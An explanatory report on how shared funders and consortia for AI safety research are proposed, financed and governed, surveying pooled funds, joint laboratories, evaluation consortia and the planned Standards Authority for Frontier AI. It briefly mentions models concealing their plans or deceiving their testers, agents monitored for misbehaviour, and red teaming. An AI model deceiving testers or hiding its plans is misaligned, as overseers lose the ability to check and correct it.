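# Neutral consortia to fund AI safety research: how they are proposed, built, paid for and governed

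## What a shared funder of AI safety research is and why people propose one

A shared funder of AI safety research is an organisation that collects money from several independent donors, such as AI companies, governments and foundations, and uses it to pay researchers. It is a type of consortium, a body that several independent organisations join and pay for to do something together. If the donors let a single process decide how to spend all the money, the arrangement is called a pooled fund.

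AI safety research is scientific and technical work on keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether people misuse them or they act in ways their developers did not intend. Its branches include alignment (getting a system to do reliably what its developers mean it to do), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a trained model) and evaluation (testing models for dangerous abilities). The field's boundaries are loose, so any estimate of its funding depends on what is included. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, for example, counts only research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential ones, while companies often report safety and ordinary computer security together.

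### Four different jobs

Bodies in this area do at least four jobs, and the same phrase, "AI safety institution", covers them all.

A shared funder can pay for research that other people carry out. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this through its Alignment Project. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had over £27 million by February 2026 and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

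A shared funder differs from a laboratory, which hires its own researchers and chooses their agenda. FAR.AI, for example, is a non-profit laboratory and not a pooled fund, even though it has several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports over $30 million in commitments for 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

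Other bodies set standards or test models. The AI Security Institute, for example, tests the most powerful models before their release, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The last job is convening, or bringing people together to share information. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, for this purpose in July 2023. That October, they and several philanthropies announced the AI Safety Fund, with an initial $10 million for grants, as Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported. Convening rivals can expose them to antitrust lawsuits. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026, commits them to regular meetings on safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*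 describes a lawsuit that already accuses four of the six of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow their products' improvement.

An organisation's success at one of these jobs is weak evidence that it would do another well. A tester needs access to unreleased models, which companies can refuse to give, while a grant-maker mostly needs judgement and steady funding.

### Neutral between whom?

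A neutral body is one that no single funder, company or state controls. A multi-stakeholder body gives formal places, for example on its board, to more than one kind of party, such as companies, governments, academics and civil society. A body can be one without being the other. For example, an association of four rival companies might treat all four fairly and still favour industry, because all its members are companies.

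It therefore matters which rivals a body is meant to be neutral between. People usually have companies in mind. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to each other for safety tests. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms through competitive use of Claude data, though both teams wanted to keep collaborating. A third party that neither company owned might have helped. Companies other than the leading developers also have a stake. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a testing body financed mainly by industry. Diena.lt's *„OpenAI“, „Anthropic“ ir „Google“ nori sukurti DI standartų instituciją* also reported a complaint from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of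 the Canadian developer Cohere, that the dominant American laboratories were building a "cartel" under cover of safety. Gomez accepted the need for safeguards but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they protected.

Neutrality between states is harder to get. The Alignment Project sits inside a British government institute and has Canadian and Australian public bodies among its backers, so it can hardly be neutral between Britain and China, though it may well be fair between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both support it. The Astralis Foundation, a charity with British and Swedish arms, funds work in Europe and Asia, including China. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what, describes Astralis as pooling money from more than a dozen donors while refusing money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. That rule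 excludes some of the richest potential donors.

Donors also differ in their approach to AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, who founded and finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits and off-switches. Schmidt Sciences also pays for safety research, but according to Manifund its wider AI portfolio leans towards making AI more capable. A fund that held both donors' money would have to decide whether a campaign for speed limits counts as safety work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has already faced a similar dispute. After backlash and delays in its 2026 round, its operating company began asking a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on grants when people disagree about whether they would do good or harm.

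### Who pays in 2026

Companies contribute largely through their own staff and computers, so their share is hard to state in dollars. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, to safety monitoring. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that when the company delayed training its next model from November to January, it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Much of this is upkeep, such as watching the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour, and outsiders may learn nothing from it. In March, before those moves, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the investment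 a "rounding error" beside the money for more powerful systems.

Philanthropy is easier to count, and one giver dominates it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on the way for 2026. The largest funders in Manifund's table, many of whose figures are best guesses, look like this:

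| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss non-profit that seeks no donations |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors |
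| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Several donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz among them |

The $409 million is larger than Coefficient Giving's own figure because Manifund adds up everything in two of its funds. With six smaller funders included, the 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, some of it counted twice, and Coefficient Giving supplies more than half. The OpenAI Foundation's entry is the least certain because, by 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

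Governments come third on the available figures, although the ranking is open to dispute. In October 2026 Britain announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute, or $161 million at the rate Hürriyet Daily News used. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money as paying for testing, research and technical standards, so not all of it is research funding, let alone funding for outside researchers. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history based on a table of 323 events up to June 2026, reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the donors' own figures, because the history counts only itemised grants, about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, and Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that in 2025.

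### The case for pooling

The first argument for a shared funder is economic. Suppose a laboratory finds a reliable way to tell when a model is concealing its plans. Once the laboratory publishes the method, every developer can use it and every government benefits, but the laboratory has paid the whole cost. Economists call such a method a public good. Each party weighs the cost against only its own share of the benefit, so each spends less than the group as a whole would want. A common fund is one way to correct this underspending, provided that the parties actually pay in.

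This does not hold for all safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew out of safety work and is now standard practice. *A genealogy of AI safety* counted 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Developers have good reason to pay for methods that improve what they sell. The shortage is probably in work that no product needs soon. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a statement from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, suggested alignment theory, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately misleading inputs) and interpretability on small models. The statement came out soon after the AI Safety Fund launched in 2023, and its list is now dated, since a number of interpretability start-ups have formed since then.

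The second argument is about conflict of interest. A safety researcher at an AI company who finds that its model is dangerous has to report this to their own employer. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund argues that companies may play down catastrophic risks to promote their products, and that outside researchers may be more comfortable voicing dissent. In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. This is the researchers' own account of a single episode. The financial incentive to work for a company is better documented. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics are $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist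 at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He adds that access to unreleased models may tempt academics even more. A grant-maker cannot offer that access without the companies' consent.

Pooling funds would free a researcher from dependence on one company, but it would not remove the influence of interests the contributing companies share, such as lighter regulation. Foundation money can also carry a conflict of interest, as the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI shows. Coefficient Giving has begun investing in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its AI policy funding stays free of a financial interest in those companies.

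Third, money from a single source can stop without warning. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, and some grantees faced demands to return money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. A pool with many contributors should survive the loss of one, though pooling does not guarantee lasting funding. The AI Safety Fund had several contributors from the start but appears to be winding down after three years, while Coefficient Giving alone has just renewed its support for the research group Epoch AI with $68 million over three years.

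Another reason to share a grant-maker is that few people know how to do the job. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers. The post is a recruiting notice for Coefficient Giving, so it may overstate the problem. Still, a shared staff would spare each new donor from hiring its own.

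### The case for many funders

One worry about a shared funder is that its mistakes would affect the whole field. Suppose any funder has an even chance of rejecting a good but unusual proposal. A single funder would reject it half the time, while four funders judging independently would all reject it only one time in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The field has some experience of concentrated funding. In 2017, according to figures in *A genealogy of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put $43.2 million into technical safety, $30 million of it in a single grant to OpenAI. There was little other money in the field to balance that bet.

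When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said that no organisation would solve the hardest problems in isolation and called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", as quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026). A common fund could pay for many such teams, but only if its committee is willing to back assumptions it does not share.

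Four independent funders also give a harmful proposal four chances at approval, and it needs only one. The extra chances are worth having for most research, where the worst outcome is waste, but there is a case for a single decision-maker when the work could itself spread dangerous knowledge.

The one-in-sixteen figure also depends on funders being independent, and today's funders are only partly so. Moskovitz is a main source of Coefficient Giving's money. He also supplies $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round (Tallinn supplies the other $34.10 million), and both men back Lightcone Commons. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on twelve part-time recommenders, and Lightcone Commons has its own evaluators, so different people advise on how the same donor's money is spent. In both bodies, applicants apply once, evaluators advise, and the funders make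 the final decisions, which shows that donors can share a grant-making process and still make their own judgements.

A new pool would therefore add the most variety in how proposals are judged if its money came from companies and governments that now fund few outside researchers, because the field would gain a funder. If it mainly combined money that existing foundations already give away, applicants would have fewer places to apply after a rejection.

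## The designs proposed since 2023

Researchers, think tanks and campaigners have published many designs for a shared AI safety institution since 2023, but few describe a pooled fund. Some would build a laboratory, others would organise model testing, and one would share findings among rival companies. They can be compared by what the body would do, who would join, who would pay, where it would be housed, and how far the plan got.

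### Joint laboratories

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project, a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, and ITER, the international fusion reactor project. The laboratory would have its own engineers and large amounts of computing power, and it would recruit leading scientists, including some who do not yet work on safety. Agreements with the leading developers would give it access to advanced models.

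The authors expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead the project, since perceptions of AI risk vary around the world. They wanted its membership to become broad eventually, so that other countries would recognise and use its research. They saw the project as a way for many parties to contribute to a public good, but did not specify a budget, a location or a rule for dividing the cost.

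They did suggest a reason for states to pay. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, while its members could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, as CERN does. This would reduce free riding, or benefiting from a shared good that others pay for. In practice, the two kinds of result may be hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, serves both safety and products, so members would have struggled to classify it.

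In 2023 Ho and colleagues listed no existing international body that supported AI safety research, although they thought Britain's planned Foundation Model Taskforce might become one. The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, which is still a national body.

Meanwhile, the comparison with CERN caught on. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites a 2025 survey in which Kevin Kohler counted fourteen "CERN for AI" proposals, from shared computing centres to international sites for safety testing. Wallsten considers the blueprint by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, the most detailed, with a proposed budget of €35 billion and a staff of 3,000.

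CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution under the ultimate control of its member countries, through a board of their representatives. Two expert boards would advise them, one on the institution's mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The second board's role implies that the institution would build and release AI systems as well as study their safety. The first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and a system of membership tiers could admit others later. The think tank's legal analysis points to a Joint Undertaking, a form of partnership under European Union law. One heading in the full report describes "an international institution that advances European goals". Such an institution would not be neutral between Europe and the United States or China, though it might be neutral between its members.

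CERN is an appealing model partly because its member states pay in proportion to their gross domestic product but have one vote each. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues report in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023) that the larger economies have occasionally sought influence to match their payments and have mostly failed. Their source dates from 1987, and CERN's physicists, unlike AI safety researchers, were not studying products sold by the member states' companies.

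Another laboratory plan shows how the search for start-up money can damage neutrality. In 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign for an international AI treaty, proposed a Global Public Benefit AI Lab. It expected the laboratory and the treaty organisation around it to cost over $15 billion. Sovereign funds and private investors would finance the laboratory, and participating states would buy licences in advance. Until that money arrived, the campaign sought donations, membership fees from states and early investments of $50,000 to $300,000. Its paper *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* promised early investors economic advantages and "decision-making influence", which would favour them over everyone who joined later.

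### A laboratory or a grant-maker?

A joint laboratory and a grant-maker could spend the same money on the same research questions, but they differ in where the researchers work and what they can access.

Ho and colleagues worried that a laboratory would hire safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. Those researchers might then understand the systems less well, and the companies would have less in-house safety expertise. Ho and colleagues suggested giving company researchers second posts or advisory roles at the laboratory. A grant-maker causes less disruption because most of its grantees stay in their current jobs.

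The better argument for a laboratory is that developers could more safely give it access to their models. A researcher with full access could copy a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Even one who can only query the model might train an imitation on its answers. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to refuse access, and a leak could also spread dangerous technology. A laboratory can restrict its membership, keep information within small teams and review papers before release. A grant-maker such as the Alignment Project, with grantees in several countries, would find it hard to enforce these precautions at every site.

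But much research does not need this protection. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities through an ordinary remote connection to a model. Interpretability research needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models. A secure laboratory is therefore most useful for work that needs the weights of the newest models, and for experiments that need more computing power than a university can buy.

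The objections to a shared laboratory are cost and politics. Wallsten argues that partners in large shared facilities are likely to fight over where to build them, how much each partner pays and who controls operations. A grant-maker can start with about $10 million, as the AI Safety Fund did, and has no building to dispose of if it closes. It can also fund teams that disagree with one another. A laboratory could do the same, and CERN runs separate experiments that check each other's results. But the laboratory's leaders would have to fund their own critics from a single budget.

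A laboratory can raise money more easily than a grant-maker because it can reserve some benefits, such as computing time and cheap licences, for paying members. A grant-maker mostly produces papers that anyone can read, so it depends more on goodwill, reputation or a legal duty to contribute.

On balance, a grant-maker looks like the better first step. It costs less to start, and its contributors could learn from the applications how much good research is held up by a lack of secure access. If a lot is, they could then pay for a laboratory with some idea of how large it needs to be.

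### Pooling money for tests

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a consortium to coordinate the organisations that test advanced models. It would set standards for these testers and certify the competent ones, but would not run a laboratory or make grants.

A developer would apply to the consortium before training a new model. The consortium would decide whether it counted as a frontier model, based mainly on how much computing power its training would use. It would then assign tests to certified evaluators according to their strengths, so developers could not shop around for lenient ones. Each evaluator would recommend approval or rejection. Frontier models would also face continuous red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The consortium might also fix the prices of frontier tests, so that evaluators did not all crowd into the best-paid specialism. Fixing prices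 might need an exception from American antitrust law, according to a footnote in the proposal.

Developers and evaluators could both join, but the authors suggest that members with a conflict of interest should have no part in decisions or standards. They do not settle on a source of funding. Evaluators could charge developers for tests and pay part of that money to the consortium as membership dues. Governments could subsidise the consortium, though they might then threaten to cut its budget. A consortium that depended on test fees would similarly lose income whenever developers ordered fewer tests.

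The proposal does not specify where the consortium would be based. The authors expected a body outside any single government to recruit more widely, but accepted that a national consortium would be easier to set up. The proposal ends with a six-step plan, from collecting feedback to forming the consortium, and suggests that a pilot might need only a few willing evaluators and one developer.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) focuses on how to pay assessors. It compares the way they are paid now to the energy company Enron's arrangement with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Under the plan, leading AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and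 civil society. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period, much as auditors of listed British companies do. This is a true pooled fund, but it would pay for assessments of particular companies' models rather than open-ended research.

They wanted the Frontier Model Forum to provide the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. They cited the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that first ran that fund, as a precedent for independent management. But Meridian had announced in June 2025, a month before their article appeared, that it would close. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the association has managed the money directly since then. The fund is apparently winding down, which leaves little to expand.

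### Working through the 0.05% formula

The Assessment Fund is unusual in saying how much each company should pay. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05% of a company's capital expenditure "related to general-purpose AI development". Capital expenditure is money for assets that last, such as data centres and chips. The payment is therefore

P = 0.0005 × s × C

where C is the company's total capital spending in a year and s is the share of it that goes to developing general-purpose AI.

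They used capital spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies, which gives a payment of between $9.5 million (0.0005 × $19 billion) and $50 million (0.0005 × $100 billion). They note that this is in the range of the average audit fee for a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Even the lower payment nearly matches the entire initial budget of the AI Safety Fund.

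But both results assume that s = 1, because the $19 billion and $100 billion are the companies' capital spending in general. Any other use of the money lowers the payment. The formula also scales with spending, so a company that spends $200 billion in 2026 would owe up to $100 million:

| Capital spending in a year | All of it counts | Half counts | A tenth counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 billion | $9.5m | $4.75m | $0.95m |
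| $100 billion | $50m | $25m | $5m |
| $200 billion | $100m | $50m | $10m |

The value of s is uncertain and depends on what counts as development. A large cloud company's data centres train models, but they also host other firms' software and answer users' questions, and the same chips can do more than one of these jobs. s could be far below one if only training and research count, and is much higher if running finished models counts too. Koivula and Tlaie do not specify what counts. Each company would have a reason to choose a narrow definition, and that choice could change the bill tenfold, as the table shows.

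A developer that rents computing power could also train a frontier model and owe very little, because it usually records the rent as an operating cost. The cloud company that owns the chips, meanwhile, might owe a large sum. A better base would be everything a company spends on developing its models, including rent and perhaps salaries, though an outside auditor would still have to check the figure.

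Contributions are voluntary, and companies that decline to pay face no penalty. The authors hope that insurers will one day charge less to companies that accept independent assessments, and that stronger liability laws will make insurance matter more. Until then, a company that stays out saves its contribution and still benefits if the fund makes the public more confident in AI.

### Members who pay in research

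Ethics Nexus, a planned charity, would pool AI safety research rather than fund it. Member companies, universities and safety organisations would contribute findings instead of money. Its staff would combine the results, look for gaps and duplicated work, and share what they learned with the members.

Its four membership tiers would differ in what members contribute and receive. Core members, mostly frontier developers, would contribute substantial original research and see the most in return. Strategic members, such as smaller AI companies, would contribute and see less. University groups and independent organisations would join as trusted members and supply theory and expertise. Observers, including the public, would get edited summaries. Members could move between tiers according to the volume and value of what they shared.

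This addresses free riding more directly than anything in the Assessment Fund, because a company that shares nothing learns little. But someone would have to judge the value of each contribution, and a rule that rewarded volume would encourage companies to pad their contributions.

Members could also keep findings to themselves for 6 to 18 months before sharing them more widely, and the rules on who may see what would only be guidelines. Companies are more likely to join on these terms, since they would not have to give up a commercial lead. But a company that learned how models can deceive their testers could withhold this for 18 months while its rivals released models with the same flaw. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, by contrast, wanted evaluators and developers to alert one another quickly about dangerous abilities, as security researchers do when they find a new software vulnerability.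 The two rules could coexist if members had to report dangers at once and could delay only new methods.

Ethics Nexus planned to hire five people and sign up five to ten lower-tier organisations in its first year, then add frontier developers by the third. The early members would join before the companies whose research they most wanted to see. The research that members contributed would not cover salaries, so the charity would still need donors.

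### An endowment from the companies

Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, wants AI companies to pay once and then have no control over the money. His proposed institute would study how to govern AI, for example by checking whether companies' safety policies change what they do. It would not do technical safety research, so it would not need access to models. He compares its role to the RAND Corporation's. RAND is an American research organisation whose scholars developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence.

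The institute would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year, and would cost about $12 million a year. A $250 million endowment from AI companies would pay for it. The donors would have no board seats, no vetoes and no way to take the money back. Wallsten argues that regular corporate funding gives companies permanent leverage, and that an endowment removes that leverage from the start.

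An annual budget of $12 million would take 4.8% of a $250 million endowment. To last indefinitely, the endowment would have to earn that much after inflation and investment fees, which is possible but leaves little room for bad years. At the same rate, a fund awarding $10 million in research grants every year would need about $208 million at the start, and more to cover its staff. An endowment is therefore more plausible for a small group of scholars than for a large research programme.

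The protection also starts only when the endowment arrives. In Wallsten's plan, two or three frontier companies and one or two foundations would first make a small commitment, enough for a board, a director and four or five scholars. The institute would campaign for the endowment during its first two years, using its early research to persuade donors. Meanwhile, the scholars would be judging companies from which their employer hoped to receive $250 million. Wallsten warns that founders have the most influence over an institution when it is created. The problem would be smaller if the companies promised the whole endowment before the institute hired anyone, but they would then be paying for an institute with no record. Wallsten prefers to prove the quality of the work first, as he says the founders of the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico, did.

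He would put the institute outside political capitals such as Washington and Brussels, so that its scholars would not become part of the politics they study, but he names no particular place. He thinks the founders should revise or abandon the design if the research has not informed a single policy, regulation or company decision after five years. When he published the proposal in March 2026, nobody had yet funded the institute.

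### A fund without company money

The AI Safety Research Fund, which began forming in 2025, promises to have no ties to AI companies. In its prospectus, it argues that the older, similarly named AI Safety Fund's reliance on these companies as donors hurts trust. The new fund only makes grants. Individuals can give from $10 a month, and the project hopes eventually to raise over $1 million a year.

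Staying independent can leave a fund with little money. This fund's initial target was $25,000 in pledges, while a single "small" grant can reach $20,000. Aether, an AI agent safety group it hoped to support, had raised $200,000, eight times that target, to cover its costs until December 2025.

The AI Safety Research Fund started quickly by operating under a fiscal host, an existing organisation that holds money for a project with no legal entity of its own. Its host, the Institute for Education, Research, and Scholarships, is an American charity, so gifts are tax-deductible for American donors. The fund arranged this in July 2025, began accepting donations in September and planned its first grants for October. Its advisers approve or reject grants, and they would become its trustees if it left the host. A larger consortium could also use a host for its first year or two, though it would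 then depend on the host's survival. The AI Safety Fund faced a similar problem when Meridian, its independent manager, closed.

Two other plans include details that most designs omit, but neither proposes a research funder. Manifund's *International AI Safety & Ethics Network* describes an association of campaign and policy groups whose members would eventually pay modest dues in proportion to their budgets. The International AI Governance Alliance chose Geneva as its seat, and its founders were incorporating a non-profit there to coordinate AI research and work towards a binding treaty.

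### What most of the designs leave open

| Design | Job | Who joins or leads | Money | Location | Stage at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Joint laboratory | Governments, developers, civil society | No budget | None named | Outline |
| Evaluation consortium (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Coordinates and certifies testers | Developers and evaluators | Fees, public money or both | None named | Six-step plan |
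| CERN for AI (CFG) | Joint laboratory | European states and partners | €35 billion budget | European Union legal form | Detailed blueprint |
| Ethics Nexus | Circulates findings | Four tiers of members | Members give research | None named | Three-year plan |
| AI Assessment Fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Pays for tests | Leading AI companies | 0.05% of AI capital spending | None named | Short proposal |
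| Governance institute (Wallsten) | Studies AI governance | Independent trustees and scholars | $250 million endowment | Outside political capitals | Detailed plan, no endowment |
| AI Safety Research Fund | Makes grants | Small donors and advisers | $1 million a year hoped for | American fiscal host | Accepting donations |

Location is the detail these proposals most often leave out. The host country's government can regulate, tax or close the body, so a proposal for an international body that names no host country leaves a large part of the neutrality problem unresolved.

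The designs also give a company little reason to keep paying if it is tempted to stop. If an assessor paid by the Assessment Fund reported that a contributor's new model was unsafe, the company could leave the next year, and the fund would lose up to $50 million by the proposal's figures. Wallsten's design avoids this by collecting all the money in advance, and Ethics Nexus could at least cut a departing member off from other members' research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that research consortia can fail when they rely on one large contributor and it leaves, but they propose no reserve fund or notice period.

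Each company has a reason to wait for its rivals to commit money first. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make the same pledge, could remove that reason, because no company would risk paying alone. Neither the Assessment Fund nor Wallsten's institute includes such a contract, although both depend on several rival companies agreeing to pay.

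## Who founds the body and who is left out

A consortium can't start if every company waits for its rivals to pay, and whoever pays first usually writes the rules. Founders draft the charter, which sets the body's purpose and powers, and they decide who can be a member. Their first payments determine the size of the budget. Later members mostly have to accept these terms, because changing a charter normally requires the consent of existing members.

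Founders can exclude others unintentionally by writing a membership definition that describes themselves. Suppose three AI companies set up a research fund and open membership to any developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A university that offers ten researchers' time cannot join, and a smaller company has to build a larger model first.

### Companies, a government agency or foundations

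The founders of the Frontier Model Forum restricted membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models and can show a commitment to making them safe. Amazon and Meta joined the original four members in 2024. The forum is an American non-profit trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, funded by its members' fees. Such associations exist to promote their members' common business interest, so there is no reason to expect the forum to be neutral between AI companies and their critics.

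A small group of similar companies can move quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's founders announced the AI Safety Fund within three months of launching the forum. Most of the forum's other work is bringing people together. It lists workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, among others, and in February 2026 it published an update on how members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The narrow membership has some use here, because companies are probably more willing to admit a weakness to five peers than to a public meeting.

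By contrast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement and technical standards, launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and premises, and can accept money, but it cannot pay the partner. The consortium could therefore help write guidance and develop tests, but it could not make grants to its members under this agreement.

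The consortium's broad membership did not stop the government from changing its purpose. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". That June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of the institute behind the consortium, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests frontier models. A pooled fund founded by a government agency would face the same risk of a changed purpose at every election.

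Foundations can choose whose influence to keep out. The Astralis Foundation, for example, refuses money from governments and major AI companies, so none of its donors can offer grantees access to an unreleased model. But because foundations do not sell competing AI products, they can discuss budgets and priorities with one another with much less fear of antitrust law. A fund started by foundations could also accept company money later, as gifts that do not make the company a member. It would be harder to make a company-founded body neutral later, because its founders would have to give up power they already held.

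### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most prominent founding effort of 2026 aims to create a standards body, and no reported plan for it includes research grants. It still matters for a research fund because the same companies would have to pay for both.

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a body to test the most capable models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for and that regulates them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

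The new body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class". Organisations with such models would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of entering the American market. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them hidden so nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough. Models below the threshold, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

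Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because testing needs expensive staff and large amounts of computing power, but he gave no figure or formula. He said only that each laboratory should resource safety research properly. In an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with a majority of independent members and said he wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year.

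Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials, and support came quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted something stronger, a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a model's release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that, three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA.

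The federal plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Chinese journalist 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on Hassabis's idea.

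Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working group was considering well-known figures to lead it, such as former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

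SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, which might duplicate CAISI's work. The companies had also not set out what SAFA could do to a developer that ignored its standards.

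They had not settled the membership either. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably not include Meta or many open-source developers, whose models anyone can download. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models crossed thresholds that SAFA would set. A company might then have to meet a standard that its competitors had written. Microsoft is not one of the three companies behind SAFA, although it co-founded the Frontier Model Forum and its leaders backed Hassabis in July.

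Dropping the government also removed the federal supervision that balanced the industry's money in Hassabis's plan. The three companies would pay for the body and choose its first leaders, and no agency would supervise it. An independent majority on the board could partly make up for this, but it is unclear whether the companies have kept that part of the plan.

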